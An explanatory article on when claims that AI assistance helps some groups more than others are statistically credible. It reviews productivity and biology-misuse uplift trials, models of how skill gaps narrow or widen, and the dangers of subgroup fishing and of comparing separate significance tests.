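# Subgroup and heterogeneous treatment effect claims in small trials of AI assistance: when they are credible

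## What it means for AI to help some people more than others

A trial of AI assistance measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers have run such trials with programmers, law students and customer-service staff and, where the worry is misuse, with people attempting laboratory or computer-security tasks. The main result is the average effect across all participants. Many trial reports also claim that the effect differed between groups, for example that AI helped beginners a great deal and experts hardly at all, that the most able people gained most, or that some group got no help. Statisticians call an effect that differs between people a heterogeneous treatment effect. Medical researchers have long made claims of this kind, with mostly discouraging results, because a trial can have enough data to estimate the average effect well but far too little to compare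 groups.

### The uplift trial

Uplift is how much access to an AI system improves human performance. To measure it, researchers randomly assign participants to one of two groups, called arms. The AI arm does a task with an AI system and, usually, the internet, while the control arm does the same task with the internet alone. Because assignment is random, the arms differ in talent, experience and motivation only by chance, so the difference between their mean scores estimates the average treatment effect of AI access.

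*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a RAND-led study based on interviews with 16 people who run "uplift" trials, calls the term a misnomer because some trials find no improvement. The interviewees also said that control arms vary widely, with some researchers allowing only basic internet search and others providing access to human experts or alternative software. This choice can change the size of the result because the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, as Holland (1986) argued in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. An AI system may help a person with a search engine much more than it helps a person with a knowledgeable colleague.

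### One person, two potential outcomes

In the usual notation, each participant has two potential outcomes. For participant i, Yᵢ(1) is her score with AI, Yᵢ(0) is her score without it, and the effect of AI on her is the difference Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). She works in one arm, so the researchers see only one of the two scores. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His example is a fourth grader who spends a year in either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. Nobody will ever see what the child would have scored after a year in the other programme.

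Testing each person twice, once with AI and once without, shows how much AI helps that person only under two assumptions that Holland spelled out. The result without AI must not depend on when it is measured, and the first session must not affect the result of the second. Both assumptions are plausible for a light switch, but much less so for a person who learned something about the task in the first session.

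A trial estimates the average Y(1) from the AI arm and the average Y(0) from the control arm. The difference between the two averages equals the average of the individual differences, but it doesn't show how many people AI helped or harmed. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people would succeed without AI and 60 would succeed with it, an average gain of 20 percentage points. AI may have helped 20 people who would otherwise have failed and harmed nobody. Or it may have helped all 60 who would have failed alone and caused all 40 who would have succeeded to fail. Both possibilities produce the same success rates in each arm, and a larger trial of the same design could not distinguish them.

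### Averages within groups

Since individual effects are out of reach, researchers ask about narrower averages. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, write the whole family in one formula:

τ(V) = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | V ]

E stands for an average, and the bar means "among people with the same value of V". If V contains no information, the formula gives the average treatment effect. If V records membership of a subgroup, it gives the average effect in that subgroup. If V includes every characteristic the researchers measured at the start, it gives the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE. This is the finest average effect the measured characteristics allow, but it can still differ from an individual's own effect, because two people of the same age, training and test score may respond to AI quite differently. Finer averages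 are also harder to estimate, because each one uses data from fewer participants.

A subgroup here is a set of participants who share a characteristic measured before randomisation, such as prior experience. Holland distinguishes variables whose values are settled before exposure to a treatment from those the treatment may have altered, such as how confident participants feel at the end of a trial. Dividing participants by their final confidence would mix up AI's effect on the outcome with its effect on who ends up in each group.

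An invented trial, which later sections reuse, illustrates the remaining terms. Its 160 participants are 80 novices and 80 experienced people, and half of each group works with AI.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 4 of 40 (10%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 20 points |
| Experienced | 20 of 40 (50%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 20 points |

An interaction is the difference between subgroups in the effect of AI, measured on a stated scale. In percentage points, the interaction in this table is 20 − 20, or zero. The definition includes the scale because an interaction can be present on one scale and absent on another, as *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) shows. This table is an example, which the section on the choice of scale explains.

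### Predicting performance and predicting benefit

In the invented trial, 70% of experienced participants and 30% of novices succeed with AI. The control arm has the same 40-point gap, so experience predicts how well people perform but not how many percentage points AI adds to their success rate. Someone who saw only the AI arm might mistake the gap for evidence that the system works much better for experienced people.

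Medical researchers call a characteristic prognostic if it predicts how well people do regardless of treatment, and predictive if it predicts how much they gain from the treatment. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* warns that studies of treated patients alone cannot generally tell the two apart. It also describes how a predictive marker can look useless in such studies. Patients with and without the marker do equally well on a new therapy, but those with it do worse on the standard therapy, so they are the ones who gain from the new one. Similarly, novices and experts in an AI trial might all reach 60% with AI. If novices reach 20% and experts 60% in the control arm, the entire benefit goes to the novices. Records that cover only people using AI cannot show who gains more from it.

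A prognostic characteristic can still help to find the people who gain most. Cuzick (2018), in *Prognosis vs Treatment Interaction*, argues that doctors often need only such a characteristic. When a treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, patients with a poor outlook get the larger absolute benefit. If AI removed a quarter of the failures in every group, the group that fails most often would gain the most successes. This argument depends on the proportion being constant, which a trial would have to check.

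An effect modifier is a baseline characteristic across which the size of an effect differs, whether or not the characteristic causes the difference. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of a randomised trial of a housing programme for homeless adults. Suppose the programme prevents more hospital stays among people with part-time work than among people without it. An agency could sensibly offer the programme first to those with work. But it could not conclude that finding jobs for the others would make the programme more effective for them, because the trial did not randomise employment, which may be a proxy for mental health.

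Trials of AI assistance randomise access to AI but not participants' experience. Experienced participants may also be older, more motivated, or more practised with chatbots, and any of these could explain a difference in gain. A trial can still show that AI helps experienced people more, which is enough to decide whom to monitor or give AI to. To learn whether training novices would make AI more helpful to them, researchers would have to control for the other differences between the two groups, or randomise the training too.

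### A difference in size and a reversal of sign

Gail and Simon (1985), writing about large clinical trials, divided interactions into two types. In a qualitative, or crossover, interaction, one treatment is better for some patients and the alternative is better for others. In a quantitative, or non-crossover, interaction, the effect varies in size but not direction. They considered qualitative interactions usually more important in medicine, because these change which treatment a patient should get, and they developed a test for them. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* gives the breast-cancer drug tamoxifen as an example of a quantitative interaction. A large meta-analysis found that it helped patients with oestrogen-receptor-positive disease more than those with oestrogen-receptor-negative disease, though both groups benefited.

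If AI assistance produced a gain of 30 points among novices and 10 among experts, the effects would differ in size. A gain of 20 among novices and a loss of 5 among experts would be a reversal. If the tool were free and an employer had nothing else to weigh, only the reversal would be a reason to give it to one group and not the other. Bi and colleagues add that differences in size also matter when the decision involves burden, side effects or a minimum worthwhile benefit, and for most real tools it involves at least one of these.

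The common claim that AI helps novices and does nothing for experts can fall under either type, depending on the definition. Under Gail and Simon's definition, it is not a reversal, because experts do no better without AI than with it. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* uses a looser definition, which counts a difference as qualitative if the intervention helps one subgroup and is ineffective in another. Gail and Simon's stricter definition is safer for AI trials, because zero effect and a small positive effect are nearly impossible to tell apart in a small group.

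### Whose uplift matters for misuse

In commercial settings, a wrong answer about who gains wastes money or training. The stakes are higher when a developer uses a trial to judge whether a model could help someone cause mass harm. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, an example policy from an AI evaluation organisation, describes two ways a model could increase the danger from chemical and biological weapons. It could enable people without technical expertise to obtain one, or help experts develop one of the most severe kind. People in the field disagree about which deserves more attention.

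The main reason to watch novices is that they far outnumber specialists. If the wish to do mass harm is equally rare in both groups, most people who have it are novices. At a rate of one in a million, a country of 100 million people would have about 100 who wish to do mass harm, and the expected number among its 50,000 specialists would be 0.05. An AI system that made novices capable of mass harm would therefore greatly increase the number of people with both the wish and the ability to do it.

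The main argument for watching experts is that AI helps them before it helps novices. Someone who knows which questions to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one can get useful help from a model that would leave a novice lost. On this view, a developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial gets its warning late. Defenders of this view add that some trained people also want to do harm. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. Each successful attempt by an expert might also do more damage. However, some specialists could do the work unaided, so AI would add little for them.

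In 2024 OpenAI reported that its model o1-preview was significantly more useful than Google to trained experts on planning tasks, but maintained that the model could not meaningfully help novices. A writer on the blog Planned Obsolescence objected that the company's test results did not clearly establish the claim about novices. The expert-first view predicts the pattern OpenAI described, but the pattern supports that view only if the finding about novices was sound.

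Much of the experimental effort has gone to novices, partly because they are easier to study. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes the company's laboratory uplift studies as tests of novices on harmless proxy tasks. An organiser of a trial with 153 novices wrote on METR's website that the trial directly addressed only one threat model, a novice using AI for laboratory work, and urged researchers to start piloting studies of expert uplift. He noted that teams of experts are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define for novel research than for tasks that follow an established protocol.

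Even a trial that included both novices and experts would not settle the dispute by itself. The expected harm from a group depends on how many of its members would make an attempt, how much AI raises their chance of success, and how much damage a success would do. A trial gives evidence about the second factor. If AI raised both groups' success rates by 20 points, as in the invented trial, either group could still be the greater danger, depending on the other two factors.

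### How small the trials are

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees had worked on 16 distinct studies, 15 of which were randomised trials comparing at least two arms. Seven of the 16 dealt in some way with misuse. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. The researchers held the interviews in July and August 2025 and found interviewees partly through other interviewees' recommendations, so the figures describe a well-connected part of the field and may miss other trials. They include unpublished work, which a literature search would overlook.

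If a trial with the median number of participants is divided evenly between two arms, and each arm evenly between novices and experienced people, each of the four groups has 27 or 28 people, compared with 40 in the invented trial. Real subgroups are rarely this even. In misuse studies, the participants are also stand-ins, because researchers can't recruit the malicious actors they want to learn about, and the "experienced" group may be whichever students or professionals agreed to take part.

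The gain might also depend on a person's experience with generative AI, not just their experience in the subject. One interviewee, who worked at an AI company, expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI and possibly much more for the same person after six months of practice. Examining both kinds of experience at once would require four subgroups in each arm, leaving about 14 people per cell in a trial of 110.

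## What trials of AI assistance have reported about who gains

Most published comparisons have found that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger performers. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies of AI at work. Eight are randomised trials, and two are natural experiments, in which researchers use differences in access that they did not create. People who started out weaker gained more in seven of the studies, which covered jobs such as writing advertising copy, legal work and taxi driving. The three exceptions, where stronger participants gained more, were on investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating.

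The list gives the direction of each result but not the strength of the evidence. Judging that strength requires an interaction test, which directly compares the gain in one group with the gain in the other, and some of the most quoted figures are reported without one.

### Weaker performers gaining most

Noy and Zhang (2023) ran an online writing experiment with 444 college-educated professionals. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this experiment, access to ChatGPT raised writing quality by about 0.45 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely results vary between people) and cut writing time by about 0.83 SD. People who performed worse at the start gained more.

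Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. They estimated its effect by comparing agents who already had it with agents who did not yet, because this was not a randomised trial. Cruces and colleagues report the average effect as 15% more issues resolved per hour. Novice or lower-skilled agents gained roughly 30–34%, and the most experienced agents gained little. Cui and colleagues combined three field experiments with 4,867 software developers. An AI coding assistant raised the number of tasks they completed by 26% on average, and by more among the less experienced.

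Cruces and colleagues mention no interaction tests in their short summaries of these three studies. Summaries that short usually omit such tests, so the studies may still have run them.

Another well-known claim is about consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023, since published in *Organization Science*) reports an experiment with 758 employees of the Boston Consulting Group. Every participant first did an assessment task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting it. For 385 of the consultants, the main task was to develop a new shoe in 18 steps, all of a kind that GPT-4 did well. The control group averaged about 4.4 for quality on a scale from 1 to 10, and the two AI groups scored 1.3 and 1.5 points higher.

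Dell'Acqua and colleagues also divided the consultants by their scores on the assessment task and reported that the bottom half benefited more. Cruces and colleagues give the improvements as about 43% for the bottom half and 17% for the top half. But Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared assessment scores with main-task scores only for people who had AI. The comparison leaves out the control group, which would show how far the two halves converge without AI.

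They would probably have converged a good deal. Across all 385 consultants, each extra point on the assessment task was associated with only 0.17 extra points on the main task, after allowing for the effects of AI. If AI had helped everyone equally, a one-point gap on the assessment task would have shrunk to about 0.17 points on the main task. (The section on errors in sorting participants by skill explains why.) The article's text reports no interaction test, although the data would allow one because the 130 control participants did both tasks.

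Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that, in Choi and Schwarcz's (2024) study of law school examinations, AI greatly helped students at the bottom of the class, while stronger students did worse with it.

### Two direct tests of the difference

Cruces and colleagues designed their own trial to measure the change in a gap. Between September and November 2025, they recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, and asked them to answer an email from a fictional boss. Participants had to diagnose a business problem from a short report and propose a solution. Half the people, roughly, had an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers had decided before the trial to compare people who had completed more than half of a post-school degree with people who had less education. They fitted this equation:

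Score = β₀ + β₁ × High education + β₂ × AI + β₃ × (High education × AI) + error

"High education" and "AI" each equal 1 for people in that category and 0 for everyone else. β₁ is the education gap without AI, and β₂ is the gain from AI among less educated people. More educated people gain β₂ + β₃, so the interaction, β₃, is the difference between the two groups' gains. The interaction test is a test of whether β₃ equals zero.

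Less educated participants gained 1.242 SD from AI, compared with 0.834 SD for more educated participants, a difference of 0.408 SD that was statistically significant at the 1% level. The more educated group scored 0.548 SD higher without AI but only 0.139 SD higher with it, so AI closed about three quarters of the gap. The remaining difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.110), so it is unclear whether any gap remained.

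Three weaknesses of the trial seem unlikely to explain this result. About a third of eligible people did not finish, but dropout rates were similar in all four combinations of education and AI access. Some people in the AI arm ignored the assistant, and the researchers suspected 13% of the control arm of secretly using AI, which reduced the contrast between the arms almost equally in both education groups. A language model, GPT-5-mini, graded the answers and might have given higher scores to text written by another model. However, two economics students graded a tenth of the answers by hand, without knowing the arm or education group, and their scores agreed closely with the model's.

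Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested the difference on a much narrower task. They showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. The AI was a 2018 model that estimates age from a face. The 493 participants in the AI arm saw its estimate for half of the photographs. The researchers measured everyone's ability on the other half, which nobody judged with AI, so they did not have to use the same answers to measure both ability and benefit.

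AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5% to 72.4%. Less able participants gained more, as in Argentina. The gain was 1.57 points smaller for each additional standard deviation of ability, and this estimate is about three times its standard error of 0.50.

The researchers also measured calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is 75% confident on average and right 75% of the time is well calibrated. Among people of equal ability, each additional SD of calibration raised the gain from AI by 1.35 points, with a standard error of 0.54. The researchers estimated that people with low ability who knew it gained nearly 10 points. But people with low ability tended to be poorly calibrated, so many of those with the most to gain from the AI made poor use of it.

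### Stronger performers gaining most

The best-known result in the other direction comes from small businesses in Kenya, where Otis and colleagues offered AI-generated business advice to a random selection of 640 entrepreneurs. As Cruces and colleagues report, the advice had no significant average effect on revenues and profits. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the AI, while those whose businesses had been doing well did better, perhaps by over 15%. If both effects are real, the sign of the effect depends on how well the business was doing beforehand.

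In an experiment at a university debating competition, Roldán-Monés (2024) found that AI helped higher-ability participants more. Cruces and colleagues consider this consistent with people differing in how well they can get value from AI. They also describe an analysis by Daniotti and colleagues (2026) of more than 160,000 software developers, in which the gains went mainly to experienced developers and early-career developers benefited little. Cui and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their field experiments, although they also studied software developers.

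In the table, a dash means that the summary by Cruces and colleagues mentions no interaction test for that study.

| Study | People and task | Grouped by | Who gained more | Interaction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 444 professionals, writing | Baseline performance | Weaker | – |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,172 support agents, staged rollout | Experience and skill | Weaker: 30–34%, against little for the most experienced | – |
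| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 software developers | Experience | Less experienced | – |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 385 of 758 consultants, product development | Score on an earlier task | Weaker: about 43%, against 17% | None in the article's text |
| Caplin and colleagues | 732 online participants, judging ages | Ability; calibration | Less able; better calibrated | Yes, for both |
| Cruces and colleagues | 1,174 adults, business problem | Education | Less educated: 1.242 SD, against 0.834 SD | Yes, significant at 1% |
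| Otis and colleagues | 640 entrepreneurs, business results | Baseline business performance | Stronger: perhaps over 15%, against a loss of nearly 10% | – |
| Roldán-Monés | University debaters | Ability | Stronger | – |

### Biology novices and the missing expert arm

Research on misuse has produced a comparison of novices and experts that is easy to misread. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of questions and computer tasks relevant to biological misuse. In the AI condition they could use several models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In the control condition they had only the internet.

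The researchers report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) rather than the share of correct answers. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, somewhat more than threefold.

For four of the question sets, the researchers also had scores from experts working without AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four. Because no expert had AI, the study cannot show whether AI helps novices more than experts.

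| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only | Experts with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 | Not tested |
| Virology | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 | Not tested |

Novices gained 0.309 on the human-pathogen test with AI. Experts scored 0.310 without AI, but their score with it is unknown, so their gain is unknown too. They would have gained more than the novices if they had scored above 0.619 with AI. On the virology test, the threshold is 0.448. The results show that novices with AI can outscore experts without it, which matters for judging how many people could do the work, but they don't show which group AI helps more.

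The comparison with experts is also uneven because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on these two tests and on a third, in molecular biology. Experts still scored higher on the molecular biology test.

The study's data cannot show whether any difference in gain between its two cohorts of novices came from the people, the tasks or the design. The 10 participants described as non-STEM answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between AI and no AI in a fixed alternation. The 47 with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics did long coding and problem-solving tasks, typically one each, in a single condition.

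Within the STEM cohort, the effect of AI varied greatly by task. On one coding task, participants with AI averaged 0.778 and those without it averaged 0.167. On a long virology task, the AI group scored slightly lower than the control group (0.534 against 0.582), but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI did not help on the virology task because everyone had received the paper explaining the method.

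### How gaps narrow by arithmetic

Larger gains for weaker performers need not mean that weaker performers are better at using AI. Suppose that AI can do a task by itself to level A and that a person working alone reaches level s. If she submits whichever piece of work is better, her score with AI is the larger of s and A, and her gain is

gain = max(0, A − s)

With an AI that would score 60 alone, a person who would score 20 without it gains 40 points, a person who would score 50 gains 10, and a person who would score 80 gains nothing. The gap between the weakest and the strongest falls from 60 points to 20, although all three used the AI equally well. Among people below the AI's level, each additional point of skill reduces the gain by one point, because the AI's work replaces their own.

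On this model, we should expect weaker people to gain more whenever AI can do most of a task unaided. Finding this pattern in a trial mainly shows how the AI's level compares with the participants' levels. The claim that AI does not help experts would then hold only for a particular AI system. If the AI in the example improved to level 90, the expert who had gained nothing would gain 10 points.

Some of the evidence fits this model closely. On the human-pathogen test of Zhang and colleagues, language models working alone averaged 0.411, and novices with AI averaged 0.413. If the experts had submitted a typical language model's answers, they would have gained about 0.10, a third of what novices gained. Experts might have gained more by combining their own knowledge with the AI's, but only a trial that gave them AI could measure how much.

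Caplin and colleagues' results fit less well. Their AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, so if everyone had copied it, differences in ability would have had almost no effect on accuracy. Without AI, people one SD higher in measured ability were about 4 percentage points more accurate. Access to AI reduced this advantage by 1.57 points, or roughly 40%.

### What happens as AI improves

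Real jobs combine several tasks, and AI may be good at only some of them. Benzell and Myers show that the answer to who gains more can then change as the AI improves, even if the workers stay the same. In the simplest version of their model, a worker has skill L₁ at one task and L₂ at another, and both contribute to her output Y. If AI can do the first task at level A, she uses it whenever it is better than she is:

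Y = √( max(L₁, A) × L₂ )

Because the two terms are multiplied, an improvement on the first task is worth more to someone who is good at the second.

For example, suppose two workers draft and check reports, and the AI can only draft them. The weaker worker has a skill of 1 at drafting and 4 at checking, so her output without AI is √(1 × 4) = 2. The stronger has skills of 4 and 9, so her output without AI is √(4 × 9) = 6.

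| AI's level at drafting | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 25 | 10 | 15 | 5 |

At level 4, only the weaker worker gains, and a trial would find that AI narrows the gap. Once the AI drafts better than both workers, they work from the same drafts, and the gap starts to grow again because the stronger worker is better at checking. At level 16, both have gained 6 compared with working alone, and a trial would find no difference in benefit. At level 25, the stronger worker has gained 9 and the weaker 8. Benzell and Myers find that the gap also shrinks and then grows in a wider family of formulas, which differ in how far one task can make up for another.

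A trial with an older model is therefore a poor guide to who gains from a newer one. Dell'Acqua and colleagues used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and much stronger models have replaced it since. On their product-development tasks, the weaker half of the consultants may still gain more today, or the larger gains may now go to consultants who are better at whatever the AI still does badly.

The fall and rise in the table depend on the stronger worker being better at both tasks, but workers can also have opposite strengths. Suppose the stronger worker has skills of 9 at drafting and 1 at checking, for an output of 3, while the weaker has 1 and 4, for an output of 2. An AI that checks at level 4 raises the stronger worker's output to 6 and leaves the weaker worker's at 2. An AI that drafts at level 4 leaves the stronger worker's output at 3 and raises the weaker worker's to 4. With the drafting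 AI, the gap is 1 before and after, but the order is reversed. Comparing only the spread of scores would miss that one worker doubled her output and the other gained nothing.

Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between the verbal and mathematical school-leaving test scores of 1,618 American workers, and no industry or occupation showed a negative correlation. They suggest, more speculatively, that this helps explain why most trials so far have found that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers, since AI has often been better than the weakest workers at a cognitive task but worse than the best.

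Skills may be related differently within a single firm. If a firm hires people of similar overall output, those who are weaker in one skill must be stronger in another. In a version of the model where similar workers end up in the same firms, Benzell and Myers find that skills are negatively correlated within each firm even if they are positively correlated in the population. A trial at a selective consultancy and a trial with the general public could therefore get different results about who gains, even with the same AI and the same task.

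### Knowing when to trust the AI

In both models, people know whether the AI's work is better than their own. Benzell and Myers admit that this assumption matters, because people did worse with AI in some trials.

The second part of the consulting experiment shows how this can happen. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave the other 373 consultants a business case designed to mislead GPT-4, in which details in the interview notes contradicted the answer suggested by the spreadsheet alone. About 84% of consultants gave the correct recommendation without AI, compared with about 71% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 plus the prompting training. If participants had always chosen the better of their own answer and the AI's, neither AI group would have scored below the control group, except by chance.

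People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. In the photograph experiment, 68% of the participants with AI scored lower than they would have by repeating the AI's estimates. Caplin and colleagues found that more confident people lost relatively more when the AI was right, and less confident people lost relatively more when it was wrong. Among people of the same ability, the gain from AI therefore depends partly on whether they know how good they are.

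Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, use the term AI literacy for the ability to recognise and adapt to inaccurate AI output. They suggest it as one reason why some studies find larger gains among the highly skilled. Less skilled people have more room to gain from good output, but if skilled people are better at spotting the AI's errors, they lose less from bad output. The gap between the two groups should therefore narrow on tasks that AI does reliably, but could widen on tasks where it is often wrong.

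This would fit the contrast between the writing trial and the Kenyan one. A professional writing a document can hand in much of what ChatGPT produces, whereas an entrepreneur who receives ten suggestions has to choose which to follow and then carry them out, and a bad choice costs money. The explanation is only plausible, because the studies also differ in country, outcome, length and grouping variable, and no trial described here varied only the need for judgement.

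### Differences in what the trials measured

Trials may disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. In the basic model of Aouad and colleagues, skill, effort and AI assistance add up to a total input, and people work until more effort is no longer worthwhile. If AI supplies part of the total, they work less and stop at the same quality as before. Quality rises only if skill and AI together exceed the total at which they would have stopped without AI. A trial that scored only the finished work could therefore miss a benefit that would show up in the time participants took. Noy and Zhang measured both quality and time, and found a larger effect on time.

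"Weaker" participants also differ greatly from trial to trial. The bottom half of the consultants in the Boston Consulting Group trial had passed a selection process that admits about 1% of applicants, and might have been among the strongest participants in the Argentine trial. AI can close a gap between groups only if the grouping variable predicts performance on the task without AI. Cruces and colleagues chose a task on which education made a difference. They cite a British study by Haslberger and colleagues (2025), with a representative sample of working-age adults, in which education did not predict performance without AI, so the study could not have found AI closing an education gap.

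All of these comparisons are between people doing the same task. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that junior and senior workers usually do different tasks, so the experiments provide little evidence about the gap between them at work. Similarly, a misuse trial that gives novices and experts identical questions can compare their gains on those questions, but an expert who wanted to cause harm might attempt something that no novice would try.

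## How chance produces differences between groups

Even if AI helped every participant by the same amount, the measured gains of novices and experts would differ, because each gain is measured by comparing a few dozen people assigned by chance to one arm with a few dozen assigned to the other. Researchers can mistake such a difference for a real one if they compare many groups and report whichever comparison stands out, or if they test each group separately, find a significant gain in only one, and conclude that AI helps that group more.

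### Many comparisons

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time when no real difference exists. If researchers run k independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

This is 23% for five tests, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

The number of possible tests grows quickly. Suppose a trial records participants' experience in the subject, education and practice with chatbots. The researchers could split each characteristic at the median or the top quarter, compare quality, speed or completion, and include everyone they randomised or only those who finished. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 possible interaction tests, which would produce 1.8 false positives on average if AI helped everyone equally. Because the tests reuse the same people, the chance of at least one false positive is lower than the 84% that the formula gives, but it is still far above 5%.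 Researchers who look at the data and then run only the most promising of the 36 tests face much the same problem, even though they will report only one test.

Medical trials record more characteristics, so they offer more subgroups to compare. In *Assessment of evidence against homogeneity in exhaustive subgroup treatment effect plots*, Bornkamp, Lu and Bretz (2026) used simulated data modelled on a heart-disease trial. From 19 baseline variables, taken singly and in pairs, they formed 1,408 subgroups with at least 50 patients in each arm. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, call chance the fundamental reason for misleading claims of subgroup differences, since a long enough search will always turn up an apparent difference.

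The best-known example of chance producing a difference between subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks, published in *The Lancet* in 1988. Aspirin reduced deaths from heart and circulatory causes over five weeks by 23%. To show how misleading subgroups can be, the investigators divided the patients by star sign. Aspirin appeared to increase deaths by 9% (standard error 13) among patients born under Gemini or Libra, and reduced them by 28% (standard error 5) among everyone else.

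This result would have passed an interaction test even though it was a fluke. The two effects differ by 37 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.008. But nobody had a reason to single out Gemini and Libra before seeing the data, and there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of twelve, so a p-value of 0.008 for one of those pairs is not surprising.

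### Significant in one group and not in the other

The other mistake can occur with only two groups. In the invented trial, AI raised the success rate by 20 points among both novices (from 10% to 30%) and experienced participants (from 50% to 70%). The usual test for comparing two proportions gives p = 0.025 for novices and p = 0.07 for experienced participants. The p-values differ because success rates near 50% vary more from sample to sample than rates near zero. A report could correctly state that AI significantly helped novices and had no significant effect on experienced participants, but a reader would probably conclude that novices gained more, even though the gains were identical.

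Each p-value shows only whether one group's gain could plausibly be zero. To learn whether the gains differ, researchers need the interaction test. If the gains are d₁ and d₂, with standard errors SE₁ and SE₂, it uses

z = (d₁ − d₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Suppose one group gains 20 points and another gains 8, each with a standard error of 8. The first gain is significant (p = 0.01) and the second is not (p = 0.32). The difference of 12 points has a standard error of 11.3, so z is 1.06 and p is 0.29. A difference that large would often arise by chance.

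Experienced scientists make this mistake too. *Confused interactions*, a post on the blog Scientifically Sound, describes a survey by Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011) of 513 articles on behaviour and the brain in leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. Among the articles that compared two effects, 78 did so correctly and 79 inferred a difference because one effect was significant and the other was not.

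Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001), in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, measured how often separate tests mislead. They simulated 100,000 trials in each of many settings, with two equal-sized arms and two equal-sized subgroups. In the settings below, the treatment had the same effect in both subgroups, so any apparent difference was due to chance. Power is the probability that the trial as a whole detects the treatment's effect. The percentages are approximate and apply to trials with at least 200 participants.

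| True effect in both subgroups | Overall result of the trial | Effect significant in one subgroup only | Interaction test significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not significant | 7% | 5% |
| None | Significant by chance | 64% | 5% |
| Real, 50% power | Significant | 66% | 5% |
| Real, 80% power | Significant | 57% | 5% |
| Real, 80% power | Not significant | 21% | 5% |

The interaction test was wrong about as often as expected. Separate tests were wrong far more often, especially when the treatment worked. In a trial with 80% power, 80% of results fall in the fourth row of the table and 20% in the fifth, so about half of such trials would show a significant benefit in only one subgroup. This is because each subgroup contains half the participants, so its own test has about 50% power, and the two tests disagree about half the time, as two coin tosses would.

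The last row matters for trials that find no overall uplift. Brookes and colleagues note that researchers are more likely to examine subgroups when the main result is disappointing. If the trial missed a real effect that is equal in two subgroups, there is a one-in-five chance that exactly one of them will show a significant effect.

Unequal or more numerous subgroups make the problem worse. Among trials with a real effect, 80% power and a significant overall result, the share that found a significant effect in only one of two subgroups rose from 57% when the subgroups were equal in size to about 74% when one was five times as large as the other. With four equal subgroups, about 85% of trials found a significant effect in some but not all of them. The interaction test, which compares all the subgroups at once, was still significant in only 5% of trials.

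### What happened to subgroup claims in medicine

Medical researchers have had decades to learn these lessons, but they still often claim subgroup effects without reporting an interaction test. Brookes and colleagues cite a review of 50 consecutive trial reports from four major journals in 1997. More than two thirds presented subgroup findings. Of those, only 43% used interaction tests, but 60% claimed a difference between subgroups. Similarly, *Subgroup Analysis in Pulmonary Hypertension-Specific Therapy Clinical Trials* found 11 trials that claimed a subgroup effect, of which only three gave the result of an interaction test.

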